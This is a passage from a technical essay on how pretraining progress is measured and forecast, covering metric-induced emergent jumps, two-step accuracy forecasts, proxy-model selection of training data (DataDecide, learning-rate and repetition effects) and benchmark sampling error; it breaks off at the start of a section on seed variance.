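This is convincing evidence about those two tasks, because the same model outputs were scored under both metrics. The evidence that the same thing happens elsewhere is weaker, because Schaeffer and colleagues had no outputs to rescore for most models with claimed jumps. Instead, they counted which metrics the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench relied on, and found that more than 92% used one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Both are among the most common ways to score a test, so this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use them.

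The jump in exact match is real even if another metric shows a smooth curve. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a user would notice the difference between a model that gets 3% of sums right and one that gets 35%. But a developer who wants to know whether pretraining is working should still look at the smooth curve.

### How the wrong options weaken the link with compute

The ten-token argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to prefer the right option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why scores on these questions are hard to predict from scale. It traces the calculation from the log probability of the correct answer to accuracy, and checks how closely the score tracks compute at each step.

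Turning the log probability into a probability is harmless, since it leaves the order of the models unchanged. The evaluator then divides by the total probability of all the listed options:

$$\text{share of the correct option} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. This brings in the wrong options, whose probabilities also change as a model improves. A model that has learned to expect a city after a question about capitals will give more probability to every city on the list. With invented numbers, three checkpoints might look like this on one question:

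| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.006, 0.005, 0.004 | 0.024, 0.004, 0.002 | 0.030, 0.006, 0.004 |
| Share of the correct option | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct option doubles each time, while accuracy goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The Brier score, a continuous alternative to accuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). It also gets worse at the second checkpoint.

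Schaeffer and colleagues ran this comparison on five families of base models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the score with compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the harder half of ARC, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer, but only 40% did when it was that answer's share of the total probability of the options. Using the Brier score instead of the share made little difference, and using accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

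This weakens the case for a remedy from the 2023 paper, in which jumps in LaMDA models' multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score. The Brier score may be smoother than accuracy, but it can't recover the information lost by including the wrong options in the calculation. The raw probability of the correct answer, which leaves those options out, remains closely related to compute, so some developers use it to compare training data in small runs.

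The correlations are for single questions, whereas a benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel out in the average. They are right in principle, but averages seem to be much more predictable than the 40% figure suggests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, recall that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on the HumanEval programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems, but the overall trend was smooth.

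### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In the cases discussed so far, the underlying progress has been smooth and only the scores have jumped. But Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks where a continuous score also stays flat (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024).

The researchers trained more than 30 models on a single mixture of English and Chinese text, with one tokenizer and one architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. When they plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly performed alike if their losses were equal.

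On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, never scored clearly above chance on any of these four.

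For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct choice also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they didn't count this as progress because, until the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, the score of a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.7 and the other letters 0.1 each has an average Brier score of 1.02 if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. It can improve to 0.75 by dropping its preference for A, without learning any facts. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement in the 2023 paper could have the same cause.

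Part of the threshold may come from the lettered format rather than a sudden gain in knowledge, if the models answered the two exams by letter, as seems likely. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked two Olmo 2 models' scores on questions answered by letter during training. In each model, the scores on all the benchmarks began rising sharply at the same point, after roughly 290 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 170 billion for the 13-billion-parameter one. A model is unlikely to pick up school science and social common sense at the same moment, but learning to answer by letter would raise all the scores at once.

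Du and colleagues have some evidence against this interpretation. Their models improved from the start on RACE, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test with a similar kind of prompt. The researchers suggest that MMLU and C-Eval have a threshold because those tests are harder.

GSM8K's arithmetic problems don't require models to answer with a letter, but the researchers scored only the final written answer, by exact match. That scoring can hide gradual progress on a multi-step solution, just as it can on a ten-token answer. The evidence for thresholds under continuous metrics therefore comes from two exams. It shows that a continuous score doesn't always reveal early progress, but probably not how often it fails to.

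The figure of 2.2 is also specific to these models' tokenizer and training text, so nobody can tell from another developer's loss whether its model has passed the threshold.

### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

If loss falls predictably and accuracy depends on loss, a developer can forecast a benchmark score by predicting the loss first. Meta did this for its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained small models with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and fitted a line relating compute to loss on a benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover lower losses.

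The flagship model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times the largest trial budget. Meta reports that the forecast was only slightly too low, but shows this for just one benchmark, ARC Challenge.

Bhagia and colleagues tested the idea on eight benchmarks, with cloze scoring. Their intermediate quantity is the task loss, which is the number of bits per byte that the model needs for the correct answer. They predict it from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

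$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training data grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. They use $N$ and $D$ separately because a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can have the same compute and different losses. A second equation, a sigmoid, turns the loss into accuracy:

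$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

It is flat near chance at high loss, steep in the middle and flat again near a perfect score. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit separately for each benchmark. For MMLU the fitted equations are

$$L = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45, \qquad \text{Acc} = 1.00 - \frac{0.74}{1+e^{-4.83(L-0.62)}}$$

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, the terms of the first equation are about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.45, which add up to a loss of 0.75 bits per byte. At that loss, the second equation gives an accuracy of about 51%. The true score was about 49%, and the fit with unrounded constants missed it by 0.6 points. Taken literally, the equations also imply that scaling this recipe would never bring cloze MMLU above about 77%, the accuracy at a loss of 0.45.

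To fit the constants, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. The ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 1% of the combined compute of the two models whose scores they wanted to forecast. These were Olmo 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, before the final stage of their pretraining.

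The table shows how far off each forecast was, in percentage points. The forecasts in the last two columns use the loss on C4, a large collection of web text, instead of the task loss.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
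| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Forecasts from the task loss are within about 2 points of the actual scores on four benchmarks, which is accurate enough for most decisions. The worst forecast is off by 10 points on ARC Challenge, the one benchmark that Meta chose to show. That benchmark has 1,172 questions, so chance can't explain an error that large.

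The ARC Challenge forecast apparently missed because the fit to the small models overstated how quickly the gains from size run out. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ for model size is 0.79 on ARC Challenge, compared with 0.23 on MMLU. With an exponent of 0.79, growing the model beyond 7 billion parameters could lower the loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte, but the real model's loss was already about 0.05 lower than the forecast.

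The C4 loss did better on both halves of ARC and had a lower average error, but Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss as the default. They give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag because those benchmarks have many questions, and they suspect that C4 happens to resemble some of the benchmarks. Their recommendation seems reasonable for new subjects, but it is a judgment that the results in the table don't prove.

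They also tried to fix the weakness that the 2024 Schaeffer paper describes by using an intermediate loss that accounts for the wrong options. When its true value was known, this loss predicted accuracy better than the ordinary task loss did, but its value was hard to forecast. On PIQA, accuracy rises from chance to 83% over a change of less than 0.05 nats, so a tiny error in the forecast loss becomes a large error in predicted accuracy. On MMLU, the error grew from under 1 point to 9.0 and 10.4 points.

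To predict which forecasts will fail, Bhagia and colleagues propose measuring how much the task loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. But one benchmark, Winogrande, has both the largest fluctuations and by far the largest error. Recalculating the correlation from their published figures without Winogrande gives about 0.33, so the rule needs more testing.

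The method is less accurate with a much smaller ladder. One that used 0.1% of the 7B model's compute had a relative error of about 12% on MMLU, instead of 1.3%. The method also works only for cloze scores, because the ladder models are too small to answer by letter. To forecast lettered MMLU, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the first half of the 7B run and the first quarter of the 13B run. Those forecasts were within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but much of the training budget had already been spent by then.

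### Skipping the intermediate step

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, think that the intermediate step does more harm than good, because errors from both steps compound. They forecast accuracy directly from compute $C$ with a law that has two constants per benchmark:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0. If each tenfold increase in compute halves $-\ln Q$, for example, a $Q$ of 25% rises to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. The law assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, 20 in their main experiments. They fitted it on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, 0.7 on ARC Challenge and 5.6 on GSM8K.

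Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to predict accuracy in one step, and got average errors of more than 30 points. The two results are compatible. In the ladder study, they fitted seven constants to 16 finished models, then predicted a 7B model that used about 80 times as much compute as the largest of them. Apple's team used a simpler formula, had many more runs and extrapolated over a much smaller range. A forecast over a factor of 6.7 is little evidence that the same law would hold over a factor of 3,800.

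Apple's team also excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy to fit. The direct method therefore has no usable data until scores on a benchmark reach that threshold.

Forecasts along a single training run can fail too. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares ways of extrapolating the ARC Challenge curve of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The typical error was 13 points for an exponential fit based on loss, 7 for a sigmoid, and 2 for a fit to the paper's own proxy metric.

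### How often the fits fail

These studies mostly use well-known benchmarks on which small models already make some progress. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined a wider sample of 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that followed a nearly straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed loss. On the others, scores fell with scale, went up and down, fluctuated too much, had no trend or rose in a sudden breakthrough.

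The 39% figure is too harsh a measure of two-step forecasts. Lourie and colleagues count tasks in the breakthrough group as failures because these tasks fit a sigmoid better than a line, and a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. But the two-step method fits a sigmoid by design, so it may predict such a task well if the small models have already reached the steep part. Tasks whose scores fall or show no trend remain a problem for any method.

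More worryingly, Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of held-out text can change which training data looks better. Comparing models with different training data requires measuring their losses on some common text. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another web-based collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better at a given loss when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

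The experimental setup also affects how scores change with scale. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one group's models but improved steadily in another's, although some models in both groups had trained on C4. The groups differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer options.

Differences in pretraining data may help explain why forecasts from loss succeed in some studies and fail in others. Du and colleagues trained all their models on one mixture of data, and each ladder also used a single mixture. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the architecture or the tokenizer changes. Two models trained on different data may have learned quite different things even if they have equal loss on some text. Loss is therefore fairly trustworthy for following one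 run or scaling up one recipe, but much less so for choosing between recipes.

### What a flat benchmark curve shows

Experienced developers have drawn the wrong conclusion from a flat benchmark curve. The largest version of GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without such a change, but only with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A PaLM model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 had also done no better than chance.

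A flat score doesn't show that pretraining has stalled or that the recipe has hit a limit. Du and colleagues found that eight benchmarks were improving while the other four were at chance. A score may also look flat because the models cover too narrow a range of losses. On BoolQ, Lourie and colleagues found no trend in one set of models with similar losses, but found one in another set with a wider range.

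The loss on the correct answers is the easiest thing to check next. If it is falling while accuracy stays flat, the model is learning something relevant that the score doesn't yet reflect, and cloze scoring, partial credit or more questions may reveal it. If the loss is also flat, that is a stronger sign that this ability is not improving, although on MMLU and C-Eval the probability of the correct choice stayed flat right up to the threshold.

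Still, a flat score may not rise later. Some of the 46 tasks showed no trend, and on others larger models did worse. Until at least some models score clearly above chance, a developer has no good way to tell these tasks from those where scores are about to rise, and should judge the run by other measures.

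## DataDecide and whether small runs pick the right training data

A team that picks its training data with small proxy models trains the large model on whichever corpus produced the best proxy, betting that this corpus will also be best at the larger scale. The candidates may be different web collections or one collection filtered in different ways.

Developers rarely learn whether they chose the best corpus, because they never train the large model on the ones they rejected. A strong final model shows that the chosen data was good, but a rejected corpus might have been better. An accurate forecast of the final score doesn't establish which corpus is best either, since the final scores from two corpora can differ by less than the forecast's error.

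### Training on the rejected data too

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They trained each combination of size and corpus three times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Training the resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The corpora include web collections such as C4, versions of one collection without its code or its Reddit posts, versions of another with stricter or looser quality filters, and blends of two collections. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens.

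DataDecide judges which of two corpora is better by the accuracy of its 1B models, the target scale, on the ten OLMES benchmarks, in the cloze format and averaged over the three seeds. It needs repeated runs because two 1B models trained on the same corpus score differently. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points on most tasks.

Magnusson and colleagues judge a method by its decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora that it puts in the right order. Let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the target scores of corpora A and B, and $\hat{y}_A$ and $\hat{y}_B$ the scores from the small models. The order is right when both differences have the same sign, which makes their product positive:

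$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } (y_A-y_B)(\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B) > 0}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Here is an invented example with four corpora:

| Corpus | Proxy accuracy (%) | 1B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 50 |
| B | 34 | 48 |
| C | 31 | 47 |
| D | 32 | 43 |

The proxies get two of the six pairs wrong, A against B and C against D, so decision accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Guessing would give 50%. Both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount, but the first leads the team to choose B and lose 2 points, while the second doesn't affect the choice because neither C nor D would have won.

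### How often the small models were right

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Ranking the corpora by the average benchmark accuracy of models with 150 million parameters orders about 80% of the pairs correctly, leaving about 60 in the wrong order. Based on the published model sizes and token counts, training one of these small models takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B model, so training one on each of the 25 corpora takes about half the compute of a single 1B target run.

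Each tenfold increase in compute raises decision accuracy by about the same amount. It makes little difference whether the compute goes into a small model trained to the end or a larger one stopped early, so a team can stop its proxy runs partway and still use the results.

The average hides large differences between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute already rank the corpora usefully. HellaSwag needs far more compute. Its decision accuracy, like that of Social IQa and WinoGrande, stays flat until compute passes a certain threshold, then starts to rise. On BoolQ, the only models that do better than chance are partly trained versions of the 1B models themselves.

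Two properties of a benchmark help explain this: how much its scores vary between seeds, and how far apart it places the corpora. MMLU has little variation between seeds, and ARC Easy spreads the corpora widely. (*Signal and Noise* (2025) combines the two ideas in a signal-to-noise ratio, which correlates at 0.79 with decision accuracy on these models.)

Ranking corpora at one size fails whenever one corpus starts behind another and overtakes it as models grow. A fitted curve could in principle predict this, so Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of the scaling forecasts described in the previous section, fitting a separate curve for each corpus. None picked the better corpus more often than single-size ranking did for the same compute. The better versions predicted the 1B scores to within about 3 points on average, a respectable forecast but too coarse to separate corpora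 that are 1 or 2 points apart. Forecasting also takes more compute, since each curve needs models of at least three sizes.

The success of single-size ranking suggests that overtaking is rare, but DataDecide also reports that the curves crossed frequently, and real crossings were hard to tell from noise. A better forecasting method could still beat simple ranking.

### Answer probability in place of accuracy

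Very small models are better proxies when evaluators score them by the probability they assign to the correct answer, which starts to change before accuracy does. Scored this way, proxies using 0.01% of the target's compute, about what it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters, rank more than 80% of dataset pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Accuracy at 1B parameters still determines the correct ranking.

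Scoring models by probability instead of accuracy helped most on the programming tests. Small models almost never write a working program, so ranking them by accuracy was little better than guessing. But they assign different probabilities to an existing correct program, and those differences predicted which corpora would produce 1B-parameter models that program better.

On two common mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed close to chance with either score. It rose above 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the 1B models by answer probability. Presumably the 1B models solve so few of these problems that their accuracy is mostly noise, which no proxy can predict.

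The total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right one, which would be surprising if the scores measured knowledge of the answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total reflects how much text about the subject the model was trained on, since a model trained on a lot of biology will assign higher probability to all the biological options. That is a reasonable basis for choosing data, but it doesn't test knowledge. Once a proxy's compute is within a factor of ten of the target's, plain accuracy tends to work better than either score, so answer probability is best used with proxies much smaller than the target.

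The Allen Institute took a similar approach when it chose the data mix for Olmo 3. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained many small models on different mixtures and scored them by bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks. They then compared the resulting ranking of mixtures with the ranking from 1B models trained on the same mixtures. The rank correlation was above 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with 1 million, the size an earlier method had recommended. This test is somewhat easier than DataDecide's because it also scores the larger models by bits per byte.

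A small model's plain loss also tends to predict that of a larger model trained on the same data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the losses of 57-million-parameter and 760-million-parameter models correlated strongly across different choices of training data, even though the larger models used 175 times as much compute. The strength of the correlation depended on the text used to measure the loss.

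### The learning rate of the proxy

DataDecide uses the same training settings for all 25 corpora at each model size. The learning rate, set by a rule of thumb, is 0.0042 for the 150M models and 0.0021 for the 1B models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that corpora should not be compared this way, even though it looks fair.

Their reason is how developers divide the work. A data team picks the corpus, then a training team tunes the settings for that corpus. What the data team should want to know is which corpus is best after tuning:

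$$D^{*} = \arg\min_{D}\ \min_{\lambda}\ \ell_{\text{val}}(D;\lambda)$$

where $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on held-out text and $\lambda$ stands for the settings. A comparison at one fixed $\lambda$ answers this only if the same settings suit every corpus about equally well.

Small runs often fail to pick the right training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a popular filtered web collection, and on a version with more of its repetitive documents removed. At one common learning rate, DCLM gave lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, also a normal choice, the version with more documents removed did better on both. A team that tested only one of these rates would not have known that the result depended on the learning rate.

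To explain the reversal, they look at a single training step. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate. The step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, a + \frac{\eta^{2}}{2}\, b, \qquad a=\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell, \qquad b=\nabla\ell^{\top} H\, \nabla\ell$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the training loss, $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the held-out loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss. The number $a$ is large if learning from the corpus also improves the model on the held-out text. The number $b$ measures how sharply the held-out loss curves along the step, and sharper curvature makes long steps less useful.

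Suppose corpus A has $a = 1.0$ and $b = 8$, while corpus B has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 4$. With $\eta = 0.01$, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0088. With $\eta = 0.1$, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07. The order flips at $\eta = 0.05$. At a small enough learning rate, the term with $b$ hardly matters, so the ranking depends on $a$ alone.

That suggests an easy remedy, which is to train the proxies at a learning rate far too low for a real model. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 recipes: ten mixtures from the Pile, three well-known web collections, six levels of quality filtering and four variants of DCLM with more repetition removed. The proxies had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the targets had 774 million and 1 billion. The researchers tuned each target separately for each recipe, searching over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay (a setting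 that keeps weights small). The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. At standard learning rates (0.0003 or 0.001, depending on the model), the proxies' ranking by loss on the Pile had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned 774M models. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. On individual benchmarks and parts of the Pile, proxies trained at standard learning rates often had correlations that were near zero or negative.

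Converting these figures to the share of pairs ranked correctly makes them easier to compare with DataDecide's. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 means getting about 78% of pairs right, and 0.92 means about 88%. So the standard proxies did at best slightly worse than DataDecide's 150M models, and using the low learning rate removed nearly half of their mistakes. The comparison is only rough because the two studies use different corpora and targets.

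Wang and colleagues also measured how much these mistakes would raise the loss. They took the few recipes that the proxies ranked highest and compared the best of these, after tuning, with the best recipe overall. With standard learning rates, a team that followed up on only one or two recipes could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's, which is a large gap. With low learning rates, the gap was close to zero.

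They recommend a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001, which is 10 to 100 times lower than normal. At much lower rates, the computer would start rounding some updates to zero. Batch size and weight decay mattered little once the learning rate was low. The low rate also made results more repeatable between seeds. A 70M proxy gave a correlation above 0.95 after about a quarter of its training.

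The diagnosis has broader support than the remedy of using a very low learning rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that at such a rate, the ranking mainly reflects how closely a corpus resembles the held-out text. Their main held-out text is the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes are pieces of the Pile. In one of their tests, the best recipe was the one with the most text that a quality filter had rated poorly. That recipe may be best for predicting the Pile but not for other purposes. However, low rates also improved the rankings on nearly all of the benchmarks and separate Pile domains they tried.

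The criticism from Wang's team applies to DataDecide, whose target models are untuned. But the team built its own models instead of retuning DataDecide's, so its results don't show how many of DataDecide's 300 verdicts would change with tuning. Few developers can tune a full-scale run as thoroughly as Wang's team did, so real projects probably tune more than DataDecide and less than that team. A proxy score depends on both the corpus and the settings used to train on it, so a team that reports the score without the settings has left out part of its protocol.

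### How often the proxy repeats its data

Wang's team never showed a model the same document twice, and listed repeated data as an open problem. Repetition matters because good data is often scarce. Suppose a team wants 100 million tokens of excellent text to make up 20% of a run of 10 billion tokens. The model will read that text 20 times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long, with the same 20% share, it will read the text 1.25 times. The trial therefore can't reveal the harm from heavy repetition, and it will overstate the benefit of giving the scarce text a large share of the training mix.

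Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the effect by mixing WikiText, a small set of good Wikipedia articles, with ordinary web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text in a trial one-sixteenth as long differed from the best share in the full run by 85 percentage points. When they also cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would, the difference fell to 10 points.

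The fix is most useful to a team that can run trials at only one short length. Without it, Zhou and colleagues got within 9 points by fitting a line through the results at two trial lengths, and within 1.4 points by using four. But the trials at those four lengths together used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

### Scoring small models on a worked solution

The remaining approach changes what evaluators measure and leaves the proxy's training alone. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) have a much stronger model write a step-by-step solution to each benchmark question. The evaluator then records the small model's loss on each token of the solution instead of asking it to solve the question. Tokens the stronger model was confident about get more weight. The idea is that a worked solution looks more like ordinary text than a bare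 exam answer does, so the loss on it can reflect what a small base model has learned.

This method, called rBridge, reached 80.8% decision accuracy on DataDecide's corpora with proxy models of under 100 million parameters. The older scores, including answer probability, needed at least 100 times as much compute to match its decisions. Koh and colleagues tested this on only two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

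*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extends the idea by computing ten statistics at each token of the solution, such as the loss, the rank of the actual token among the model's guesses, and whether it is among the top few. It averages each statistic in eight ways that weight the tokens differently, which gives 80 possible scores from one pass of the model over the text. For DataDecide, Llama-3.3-70B generated the solutions.

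The best score for ranking the 25 corpora was top-5 accuracy weighted by frequency:

$$\frac{\sum_t f(y_t)\,\mathbb{1}\left[y_t \text{ is among the model's five most probable tokens}\right]}{\sum_t f(y_t)}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the solution and $f(y_t)$ is how common that token is across all the solutions. Take four tokens with frequencies 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose the model has the first two among its top five guesses but not the others. Unweighted, it scores 50%. Weighted, it scores 0.06 / 0.071, or 85%. The common tokens dominate, perhaps because models this small miss most of the rare ones whatever they trained on.

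The table sets the results side by side. Compute is for one proxy, as a share of one 1B run.

| Score of the small models | Judged on | Compute | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 150M models | Average of ten tasks | 2% | About 80% |
| Answer probability | MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, HumanEval and MBPP separately | 0.01% | Above 80% |
| rBridge | ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA | Under 1% | 80.8% |
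| Frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy | Average of ten tasks | 0.001% | Above 85% |

Benchmark accuracy matches the last row only when the proxies use more than 10% of the target's compute, which is the basis for the Mila group's claim of a 10,000-fold saving in compute. The saving is real, but accuracy is a weak baseline because answer probability already needed far less compute. The comparison with rBridge is more informative. The new score did better at almost every compute budget, and it needs only the text of the solutions, so people or closed models can write them. However, the group used its own reproduction of rBridge, with a different model writing the solutions.

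A more serious problem is that the researchers picked the best of 80 scores after seeing how each did on these same 25 corpora, which makes the winner look better than it is. They acknowledge that no single score is best everywhere. When they ranked 18 finished reasoning models instead of corpora, the best single score was one that favours rare tokens. In that test, loss on generic web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with benchmark results, against 0.81 for a learned combination of the new scores. They didn't test generic loss on the 25 corpora. A team with new corpora would have to choose its score in advance, and nobody in these studies has shown how well that works.

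### What a 1B target leaves out

All these decision accuracies treat the 1B model's multiple-choice results as the truth, but developers usually want to choose data for much larger models. DataDecide's target, a 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens, took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 54,000 times as much. If the ranking of corpora changes between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, it may well keep changing above that. Repetition also becomes a bigger problem in longer runs, because good data runs out.

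The choice of tasks is just as narrow. DataDecide's ten cloze benchmarks suit a 1B model, but developers now care more about mathematics, long programs and agentic tasks. Koh and colleagues left the harder reasoning tests out of their ranking of corpora because the scores of models this size are too noisy, and the Mila group knew of no equivalent of DataDecide for reasoning.

Post-training is missing as well. Koh and colleagues found that rBridge scores from a 1B model tracked a 13B model's results after supervised fine-tuning more closely than the alternatives did. But they varied how long the models had trained on a single corpus, so the result doesn't show whether rBridge scores predict which of two corpora would give the better model after fine-tuning.

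## Benchmark noise and the test suite built for Olmo 3

Small models can rank two corpora wrongly because the correct ranking changes as models grow, or because chance raised one of the scores. Chance affects scores in at least three ways. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, the outcome of a training run depends on its random seed, and a model's score fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. Developers can measure all three effects, and the Allen Institute did so on a large scale and used the results to decide which tests would guide the training of Olmo 3.

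### Sampling error and paired questions

ARC Challenge has 1,172 questions. Suppose a model answers 35% of them correctly. If those questions are a random sample of all the similar questions someone could have written, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{1172}}\approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. With unlimited questions, the model's score could easily turn out 2 points higher or lower.

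When comparing two models whose errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2 points. A second model that scores 37% is then ahead by only one standard error, which is very weak evidence that it is better.

But the two models take the same test, and they tend to find the same questions hard. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. Let $u$ be the share of questions that only the first model gets right, $v$ the share that only the second gets right, and $n$ the number of questions. The standard error of the difference is

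$$\sqrt{\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

If $u$ is 6.5% and $v$ is 8.5%, the gap is still 2 points, but its standard error falls from 2.0 to 1.1 points. Pairing the answers requires only keeping the result for each question, which published tables leave out.

### Training the same model ten times

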